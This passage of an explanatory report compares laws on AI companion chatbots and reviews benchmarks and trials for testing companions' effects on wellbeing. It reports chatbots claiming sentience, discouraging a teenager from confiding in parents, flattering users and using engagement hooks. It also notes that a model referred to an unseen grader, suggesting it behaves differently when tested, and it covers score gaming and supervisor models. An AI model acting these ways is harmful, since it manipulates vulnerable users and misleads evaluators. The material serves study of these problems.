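| China, Interim Measures (July 2026) | Everyone; a further prominent notice for users who seem dependent | Everyone: reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Intervene; contact a guardian or emergency contact | No fostering of dependence; easy exit; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
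| EU, AI Act Article 50 (August 2026) | Everyone, by the first interaction, unless obvious | None | None | None |
| New York, Article 48 (January 2027) | Minors: no claims to be human, alive or emotional | None | No encouragement of self-harm; Article 47 still applies | Minors: no flattery, simulated relationships or use of old personal information |
| California, Adam's Law (mostly July 2027) | Children: repeated during long conversations | Children: one hour a session and two hours a day by default | Refer to crisis services; extra steps if the threat is imminent | Children: memory and push notifications off by default; no flattery or simulated romance |

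Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. For those six months, California will not require break reminders for a 15-year-old, although the general notice and the crisis protocol will still apply.

Penalties vary widely. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $25,000 per violation of Article 48, as well as the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Adam's Law sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. China's largest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A large company could easily pay that, so the authorities'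 power to shut a service down is probably the stronger deterrent.

Adam's Law also requires independent safety audits from 2029, but companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The federal government could also challenge the state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to contest state AI laws in court, though Nelson Mullins notes that an order lacks the force of an act of Congress.

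The EU may soon go further. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the proposed EU KIDS Act would stop chatbots from acting as "human friends" to minors, to reduce emotional dependence. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Neither proposal is law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on that act.

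### Notices that the companion is not human

A notice that a companion is an AI works by correcting the belief that it is a person, and few users believe that. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a computer program. The New York Times reported that Setzer knew his character wasn't a real person, and that a message above every chat said the character's words were made up. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labeling advice as AI-generated did not make it less influential.

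A notice can still protect someone who meets a chatbot posing as a person, for example on a dating site. California's general rule and the EU's target this kind of deception. A company selling an "AI girlfriend" app could plausibly argue that nobody is misled, so its adult users might never see a notice under either law. New York and China require a notice even when nobody is misled.

Users are more often mistaken about what the AI is like. In the chat logs of people who had suffered delusional spirals, chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. A banner every three hours can do little to counter that. It would be more effective to stop chatbots from making these claims, as both new state laws do for minors. Adam's Law forbids a companion from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, or that it understands the child because of a special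 relationship between them.

Article 48 goes further by barring outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. It has the same drawback as Pattie Maes's proposed rule, so companies will have to find ways for the chatbot to disagree with a teenager without presenting the disagreement as an opinion.

The main objection to repeated notices is that they may hurt the people who most need company. A widow who has talked for three hours about her husband's death knows she is talking to software. A message reminding her may make her feel foolish or more alone, and it doesn't give her anyone else to talk to. The evidence is indirect. In the British trials of relationship-seeking AI, cold replies hurt some people, but a short notice from a friendly companion may not have the same effect.

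One reply is that the notice doesn't have to interrupt a confession or sound like a reprimand. An app could show it at the start of the day, outside the character's messages, and keep a small permanent label on the screen. New York's law fixes the interval and the basic content but leaves the wording open. "You're talking to an AI. Your chat is saved if you'd like to stop here" meets the requirement without telling a lonely person that nobody is there. Developers would need to test such wording with isolated users, who may not find it as harmless as a lawyer would.

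### Break reminders and time limits

A break reminder interrupts a habit and gives users who see it a chance to decide whether to continue. Judging by the short conversations in the MIT and OpenAI trial, a reminder after three hours of continuous use would hardly ever reach an ordinary user. It could also miss a heavy user, such as a boy who talks to a companion for five hours a day in six 50-minute sessions.

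China's reminder is also based on continuous use, but its two-hour interval is shorter. Latham & Watkins' summary ties the reminder to signs of dependence, whereas the full text applies it to everyone. Applying it to everyone is better, because a company that had to identify dependent users first would miss many of them.

A companion can also counteract a reminder with its next message. An app could display a legally compliant break notice and then have the character use the kind of hook that kept people longest in the farewell experiments.

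China's measures require the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by a button, a voice command or a keyword, and forbid it from continuing the conversation to keep them there. From July 2027, companies in California will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. No law in the table gives American adults the same protection.

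Adam's Law replaces the reminder with a time limit, set by default to one hour a session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. The daily limit would stop the boy with six short sessions after two hours. But it covers only the chatbots that one company controls, so he could then move to another company's.

The evidence for a time limit is weak, because the MIT and OpenAI trial showed only a correlation between heavy use and dependence. With a limit, users might spend the freed time with friends, or they might just watch videos. The case for a limit is stronger as a precaution for children, because it doesn't affect light users and a parent can relax it.

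A cap could also abruptly cut off a girl who starts describing abuse at home in the 58th minute, which would be cruel and possibly dangerous. The statute makes no exception to the default limit for a child in distress, although its crisis duties apply at any time. A careful design would warn children ten minutes before the end, avoid opening new subjects, and keep crisis contacts available after the chat closes.

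### Referring users to crisis help

Crisis rules require a company to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to people who can help. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* names the American 988 hotline as an example. A referral takes little effort, and someone who didn't know about the hotline may use it.

Referring a user to help is not enough if the companion also discourages them from seeking it. In its response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family says it also discouraged him from turning to his parents, which is compatible with OpenAI's claim. Adam's Law addresses this by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from discouraging a child from telling a professional or another suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

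There is less agreement on what a company should do beyond a referral. China requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly at risk, and users of any age have to supply contact details when they register. When a threat is credible and imminent, Adam's Law requires companies either to notify a parent whose account is linked or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them choose the second option instead. A company that notifies a parent must tell the child, and it may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm.

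A simple calculation supports a stricter test for alerting parents than for showing a hotline. Suppose 100 of 100,000 young users are in immediate danger, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 children in danger and 999 who were not, so more than nine in ten alerts would be false. An unnecessary hotline link is a small nuisance, but an unnecessary alert to parents could reveal a child's sexuality to a hostile family or teach the child not to confide in anyone. Human review of the most serious flags would reduce such errors, but it would also mean that a stranger reads the child's conversation.

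Companies can also handle danger by switching the user to a different model, as OpenAI did with sensitive ChatGPT conversations. A person who has just disclosed something painful may experience the change in manner as rejection. The companion could keep its tone while becoming more careful about what it says.

From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This figure will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more distress, better detection or more false alarms. It also won't show whether anyone called the hotline. Regulators would learn more if trained reviewers checked a sample of conversations for cases the system missed.

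### Age checks and their cost to privacy

Under SB 243, a company owes extra protection only to users it knows are minors, which gives it a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes this incentive because a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

For apps, the main method of checking age will be a signal from the device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to record an age when someone sets up an account and to pass apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult, so the chatbot company does not need to see a passport. But a child who borrows an adult's tablet may appear to be one, and the signal may not be available in a web browser.

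For browsers, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow rules that California's attorney general has proposed for social media. Companies could estimate age from a photograph of the face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that reveal only an age bracket. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimates, and its draft regulations would allow largely the same methods.

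The privacy objection is especially strong for companions. People tell them about affairs, illnesses and crimes, and an identity check could link those disclosures to a legal name. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how such records can pass to a new owner. Adults with good reason to stay anonymous, such as those planning to leave a violent partner, might give up a service that helps them.

New York's new law addresses part of this objection. Companies must offer more than one age-check method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies have little time to prepare before January.

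California's other option is to protect everyone, which avoids the age check. But the time limits and the memory restriction would then apply to adults too, unless the company actually knew they were adults. Few companies will want to cap a paying customer at two hours a day, so most will probably check ages. A general assistant might reasonably apply some of the protections to everyone, such as the ban on flattery, and check age only when a user asks for a romantic character or a longer session. Fewer people would then have to prove their age, though this approach would not satisfy the statute as written.

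Age is also only a rough guide to who needs protection. The Chinese legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and argues that the rules should also consider a user's mental state. A 30-year-old man in a psychotic episode may be in more danger than a contented 17-year-old girl. But to apply such a rule, a company would have to assess its users' mental health, which would intrude on their privacy far more than recording their age bracket.

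### Bans on rewards that drive engagement

Reminders and caps limit how long people use a companion without changing what developers reward it for. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), an earlier version of California's bill would have banned operators from using unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use. Slot machines hold people's attention in a similar way, because players never know when the next prize will come. The enacted law does not include this ban.

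China's measures come closest to regulating a service's objective. Providers may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal. They also may not indulge users to the point of creating dependence and damaging their real relationships. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) quotes a law dean who expects these rules to push companies away from immersive experiences that keep users returning.

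A rule about goals is hard to enforce, however, because companies are unlikely to write down that they intend to cause addiction, and social reward hacking can happen without anyone planning it. Regulators could ask which signals developers rewarded and whether replies that prolong a conversation became more common during training. In China, inspectors could start with the required safety assessments, which cover training data and how long people use the service. Services need an assessment before they launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

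The American laws mostly ban particular behaviour towards minors instead. Under Adam's Law, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from asking a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving excessive praise. New York prohibits engagement-driven outputs only when they override the chatbot's safety rules, so it does not cover ordinary streaks and cliffhangers. Compliance with specific bans is easier to check, but developers can invent tactics that lawmakers did not list.

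California's memory rule fits the research unusually well. It turns off persistent memory for children by default, but lets users aged 16 and over continue saved conversations if the company doesn't build lasting profiles from them. This keeps some continuity while removing such profiles, the form of memory that usually increased sycophancy most in experiments.

### What teenagers may lose

Some teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support have no parent or school counsellor to turn to instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to California's parallel social media law because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The same objection applies to restricting companions, perhaps more strongly for a gay teenager in a hostile home who has nobody safe to ask.

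The new laws still allow some support. Adam's Law expressly permits age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and although it bans encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot, the chatbot may still answer a child who is upset. New York's version is stricter. If a girl says on Monday that she is afraid to tell her mother about failing an exam, the chatbot may not use this on Wednesday to ask how the talk went, nor may it ask about her feelings unprompted. These rules would prevent a good deal of manipulation, but also some ordinary kindness that could encourage her to talk to her mother.

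Companies may respond by excluding minors completely. Under Adam's Law, a company that does so must check ages and explain publicly how it does this, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Exclusion is therefore cheaper, and Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chat before the law existed. Teenagers who already had a companion can grieve when they lose access, and some will look for a replacement on a service that ignores the rules.

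The best reply to this objection is that few of these teenagers need a romantic partner that flatters them and discourages them from leaving. A chatbot can listen, give accurate information and help a teenager plan a difficult conversation without pretending to love them. China takes roughly this approach. It bans virtual partners and relatives for minors but allows other companions, with a parent's consent for children under 14. The consent rule still fails children whose parents are the problem. Services should offer these children at least a limited mode that needs no parental account, keeps no profile and can connect them to a trained person.

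## Testing a companion's effect on wellbeing before release

Developers need to find out whether a companion is good for its users before they release it, because a change to a popular companion can reach millions of people within days, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. Confirming that an app shows a break reminder doesn't answer this question. Since the GPT-4o release, researchers have built several benchmarks for companionship, each a fixed set of test prompts or simulated conversations with a scoring rule. These benchmarks measure what a companion writes, not whether its users are better off, which is much harder to measure.

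### INTIMA: scoring single replies

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the *INTIMA* benchmark from users' own accounts. They collected 698 posts containing the word "companion" from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and picked out 53 detailed personal stories. From these they listed 32 behaviours, and three language models wrote prompts in which a user shows one of them. The benchmark has 368 prompts in four categories.

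| Category | What the user's message might show |
|---|---|
| Assistant traits | Giving the AI a name, or finding it funny or understanding |
| Emotional investment | Talking to it every day, or losing track of time |
| User vulnerabilities | Loneliness, grief, or using the AI in place of therapy |
| Relationship and intimacy | Friendship, love, or preferring the AI to people |

A judge model, Qwen-3, reads each prompt with the companion's reply and rates eight traits as low, medium or high. Four reinforce companionship: uncritical agreement, human-like expressions, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four keep boundaries: directing the user to other people, saying that the AI can't replace a professional, mentioning its limits as a program, and declining a human role. A reply can show both kinds of trait or neither.

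All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more often than they kept boundaries.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Reinforced companionship most; kept few boundaries with vulnerable users |
| Phi-4 | Reinforced companionship least; suggested professional help to a user with depression |
| o3-mini | In between; directed users to professionals or other people, including when they were vulnerable |
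| Claude Sonnet 4 | In between; most likely to decline a human role when users spoke of love or friendship, but kept few boundaries with vulnerable users |

Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models' boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. This conclusion fits Claude and Gemma better than o3-mini. All four models tested explained their limits properly when a user said the AI was "growing", so they could keep boundaries but didn't do so consistently. Because newer models have since replaced these four, the method is now more useful than the ranking.

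A reply that reinforces companionship is not necessarily harmful. INTIMA treats follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, so a companion could be marked down for asking "How did he sound?" when a user has just phoned his father for the first time in two years. Referring a grieving man to a counsellor in the first sentence would count as keeping a boundary, but he might take it as a refusal to listen. A single reply also can't show whether the companion would keep the same boundary ten messages later.

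### CompanionBench: users who hold back

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests companions in whole conversations with 500 simulated characters, each in a Chinese and an English version. A language model trained on real users' messages plays the characters. Each character will share some things with anyone, some only after feeling heard, and some only with a person they deeply trust. Hidden rules, called a disclosure gate, control when the character moves from one of these layers to the next. An understanding reply can open the next layer. Judging, lecturing or rushing the character closes it, and the character regains trust more slowly than they lose it.

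In the team's illustration, a woman says she is getting married next year and is terrified of marriage. One reply says that marriage seems to her like giving up her say over her own life, and she admits that this is what she fears most. A second says she has a lot to carry, and she reveals nothing new. A third calls her "sweetheart", says such fears are normal and predicts that the couple will be happy. She answers only "mm." The third reply sounds the warmest, but it stops her from disclosing more because she dreads being told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. The simulation can therefore distinguish substance from warmth, since affectionate wording alone doesn't lead the simulated user to disclose more.

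Liu and colleagues score each conversation in two ways. AI judges rate ten capabilities from 1 to 10, including recognising emotions, staying with uncertainty instead of rushing to fix it, and challenging the user at the right moment. Separately, a judge labels each reply as advancing trust, neutral or damaging, and notes how much the user disclosed. The researchers then use fixed rules to determine whether the companion had earned that disclosure.

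The team ran 28 models through a 20-turn conversation with every character. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | Overall quality (1–10) | Replies that earned trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.27 | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.24 | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.21 | 43.3% |
| Doubao character model (newer) | 6.99 | 26.1% |
| MiniMax M2-her | 6.56 | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.83 | 12.3% |
| Doubao character model (older) | 4.28 | 4.2% |

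The two Doubao models and M2-her, which their makers optimised for role play, all ranked near the bottom, so playing a character convincingly is apparently a different skill from supporting someone. Even the best models were weak at challenging users and helping them manage their emotions. Empty encouragement and forced cheerfulness were among the most common faults in almost every model.

GPT-4o ranked second from last on CompanionBench in both languages, yet users protested when OpenAI withdrew it. They may have loved its warmth despite getting little substantive support, or they may have valued something the benchmark doesn't measure. The study can't show which explanation is right because it has no human baseline.

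The two scores overlap more than the design suggests. Across models, the share of replies that earned trust correlated at 0.94 with overall quality. The depth of disclosure the models reached correlated with quality at only 0.25, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that depth adds something new. But no model came close to the deepest layer in 20 turns. The models' average depths all fell between about 1 and 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, and a range that narrow tends to lower the correlation.

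Rewarding disclosure can also cause problems. With other capabilities held equal, models that were better at challenging users elicited shallower disclosure, so training for disclosure might make a model less likely to disagree. Raedler and colleagues list drawing out confidences as one of the ways companions create dependence, and none of the ten capabilities concerns whether a user relies on the companion too much. CompanionBench therefore tests the quality of support, while INTIMA tests how strongly a reply invites a bond. A companion that responds to good news with delight might score higher on CompanionBench but lower on INTIMA. An average would hide this conflict, so developers should look at the two scores separately.

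### SHIELD: a second model that supervises the first

Developers can also have another model check replies as the companion writes them. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, an existing language model given instructions to do this. SHIELD reads the user's message and the companion's reply, and adds a warning if it finds any of five problems: emotional over-attachment, violations of consent or boundaries, unethical role play, manipulation to prolong a conversation, and encouragement to withdraw from other people.

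The test had 100 prompts: 18 for each problem and ten ordinary technical questions as controls. The team gave them to five models, and a psychotherapist on the team judged the 498 usable replies. Without SHIELD, 10% to 16% of each model's replies were inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies (59%), so 3% to 8% of each model's replies were inappropriate and unflagged. It left 95% of the appropriate replies unflagged. When its instructions named the five problems without defining them, it caught only 30% of the inappropriate replies. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, caught none of them when the team used it as the supervisor.

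The team counted each flagged reply as a prevented harm but did not test whether users heed the warnings. A note under the reply may not do much to help a user who has just read "I need you here".

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because the test prompts deliberately provoked bad replies. If only 1% of a real companion's replies were inappropriate, nearly nine in ten of SHIELD's warnings would be mistaken, and users would soon ignore them. SHIELD may be more useful before release, when it can pick out simulated conversations for people to review and a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time.

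Each test conversation consisted of one message and one reply. A supervisor that sees one exchange at a time cannot detect a pattern that develops over many conversations. For example, saying "I'm glad you stayed in" once is friendly, but a companion that says it every Friday for two months may encourage someone to stop going out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance in which language models grade whether replies break its policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made the test part of its standard safety checks before a release. By August 2026, it was also testing for emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users that try to provoke bad replies.

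OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for a ChatGPT update, shows that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, down from 98.9% for the previous version. OpenAI considers the two versions comparable on this test, but it found a statistically significant decline on self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%. In experiments with real users, it saw no increase in bad replies in either area, and it released the model while continuing to investigate the discrepancy.

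The discrepancy may be harmless, because the simulated conversations are deliberately more difficult than most real ones. But an experiment on ordinary traffic can easily miss harm to a small group, and reassuring signals from real users also misled OpenAI in April 2025. The scores measure only how well the model follows OpenAI's own rules, and OpenAI warns that they do not estimate how often the model breaks them in normal use.

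OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance for users under 18. It also states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on emotional reliance. In the self-harm tests, Claude without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an app gives a model) responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk, but only 60% of longer conversations were appropriate throughout. Part of the gap exists because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, the 60% rose to 94%. A company that builds a companion on Claude writes its own instructions, so it has to test its finished app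 in long conversations rather than assume it will get the better result.

### Benchmarks of effects on people

In the Center for Humane Technology's interview, Maes and Pataranutaporn propose benchmarks that measure a model's effects on people instead of assessing its replies. These would show how the model affects people's loneliness and emotional dependence, and whether it leads them towards or away from other people. Pataranutaporn hopes developers will be able to simulate or evaluate these effects whenever a new model comes out.

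This is the right thing to measure, but a quick benchmark probably can't measure it, because simulated users have no real friendships or sleep for a companion to disrupt. Before using simulated scores to predict effects on people, researchers would have to show that companions with better scores also leave real users better off in trials, and nobody has yet done so. Pataranutaporn calls the MIT and OpenAI trial a starting point, but the versions of the chatbot in that trial did not differ significantly in their effects, so its results can't be used to develop a benchmark that predicts such differences. Researchers would need trials that compare chatbots with greater differences in design or include far more participants.

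### How such tests can mislead

Liu and colleagues found that AI judges gave models from their own company about 0.2 to 0.3 points more. Excluding those judges avoids this bias but introduces another, because some judges are stricter than others. Suppose one of three judges typically scores 0.5 points below the average of the three, and the other two score 0.2 and 0.3 above it. A model that the strict judge doesn't score gains 0.25 points on average, while an equally good model that the most lenient judge doesn't score loses 0.15. The difference of 0.4 is about the gap between first and eleventh place in the English ranking.

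Liu and colleagues therefore keep all the judges and treat each score as the sum of the model's quality, the judge's usual strictness, and random error. They estimate quality and strictness together, then rank models by quality alone. This removes differences in strictness and reduces the effect of favouritism, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share. When the team repeated the judging, the rankings were almost identical, so the judges are consistent, but they may still be wrong. Checking their accuracy requires people, preferably companion users as well as clinicians. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions came from a mostly male, European team of psychiatrists and neuroscientists.

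Simulated users are least reliable in how they open up to a companion, which is the behavior the test relies on most. In the real conversations used to train CompanionBench's simulator, only 2.28% of users' messages contained deep disclosure that the AI had earned, so the team added artificial examples. The way simulated users open up is therefore based partly on psychological theory rather than observation. Anthropic classed one of its own results, on political influence campaigns, as inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated.

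Models may also behave differently in a test than in normal use. Anthropic reports that in about 5% of the relevant training episodes, including those meant to teach good conduct, Claude's written output referred to a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. A companion that keeps its boundaries only when a conversation resembles a test would pass, even though it would not keep them in ordinary conversations with users.

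The year-long surveys suggest that some harms take months to appear, but models don't last that long. OpenAI's August report compares the new models with three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, two of them updates from May and June. A six-month trial of any of these would have outlasted the version it tested. Long trials make more sense for features that persist from one model to the next, such as memory or the way a companion says goodbye.

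Developers can also use any score as a training target. A companion trained to do well on INTIMA might simply learn to end every reply with "Remember to talk to your friends too." One of o3-mini's replies came close to this, telling a user that it was there at any time and then adding that she deserved support from the people around her. Maes suggests giving models benchmarks to optimise, and Liu and colleagues propose using theirs as a training reward. Either approach could improve companions, but developers would need different tests to check whether it had. Ben-Zion and colleagues kept their prompts out of their public files so that future models would not be trained on them.

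### From prompts to people

No single test avoids all these problems, but a developer can use cheap tests to reject bad designs early and save the expensive ones for designs that pass. Suppose a company wants to give its companion a longer memory.

| Stage | What the company does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sends several hundred messages to the finished app, with and without stored memories | The new version agrees too readily, claims to need the user or disparages other people more than the current one |
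| Simulation | Runs long conversations that include goodbyes, bad news and mistaken beliefs; people check a sample of the judges' scores | Boundaries weaken as the conversation goes on or the user becomes more distressed |
| Randomised trial | Gives consenting adults the new or the current version for several months | The results cannot rule out a harm larger than a limit set in advance |
| Monitoring | Releases the new version but keeps a random group of users on the old one | Dependence rises or contact with other people falls compared with that group |

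A small trial will rarely find statistically significant harm, even when the companion is harmful. If a company could release any companion that showed no significant harm, it would do best to run tiny trials. Under the stopping rule in the table, it has to recruit enough people to show that any harm is small.

For a limit of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people to have an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are really equal. That is about 390 people per group for a limit of 0.2 and about 1,570 for a limit of 0.1. The company would need about 4,400 per group to rule out an effect of 0.06, which is how much the topic of conversation affected emotional health in the British trials. The larger trials are beyond most university budgets, but these numbers are small for a company with millions of users.

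Participants should answer questions about loneliness, dependence and contact with other people before the trial, at its end and some months later. The company should recruit enough heavy users to analyse them separately. Independent clinicians should have the power to stop the trial. To learn whether the companion helps at all, the company would need a third group without the companion.

Monitoring can then reveal problems too rare to show up in a trial. Anthropic has graded real conversations with Claude for signs such as attachment, dependency and vulnerability, on scales from none to severe. The Decoder reports that emotional attachment appeared in one interaction in 1,200, and reliance and dependency in one in 2,500. Conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not say why, since its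 users and their habits had also changed.

Keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version would help solve that problem, because outside changes affect both groups alike. Detecting a doubling from one in 2,500 conversations to two in 2,500 would take about 60,000 conversations in each group, or more if the same people contribute several. A large company could collect that many in a day. It would have to tell users about the comparison and let them opt out, and it could not withhold an urgent safety fix from anyone to keep the comparison going.
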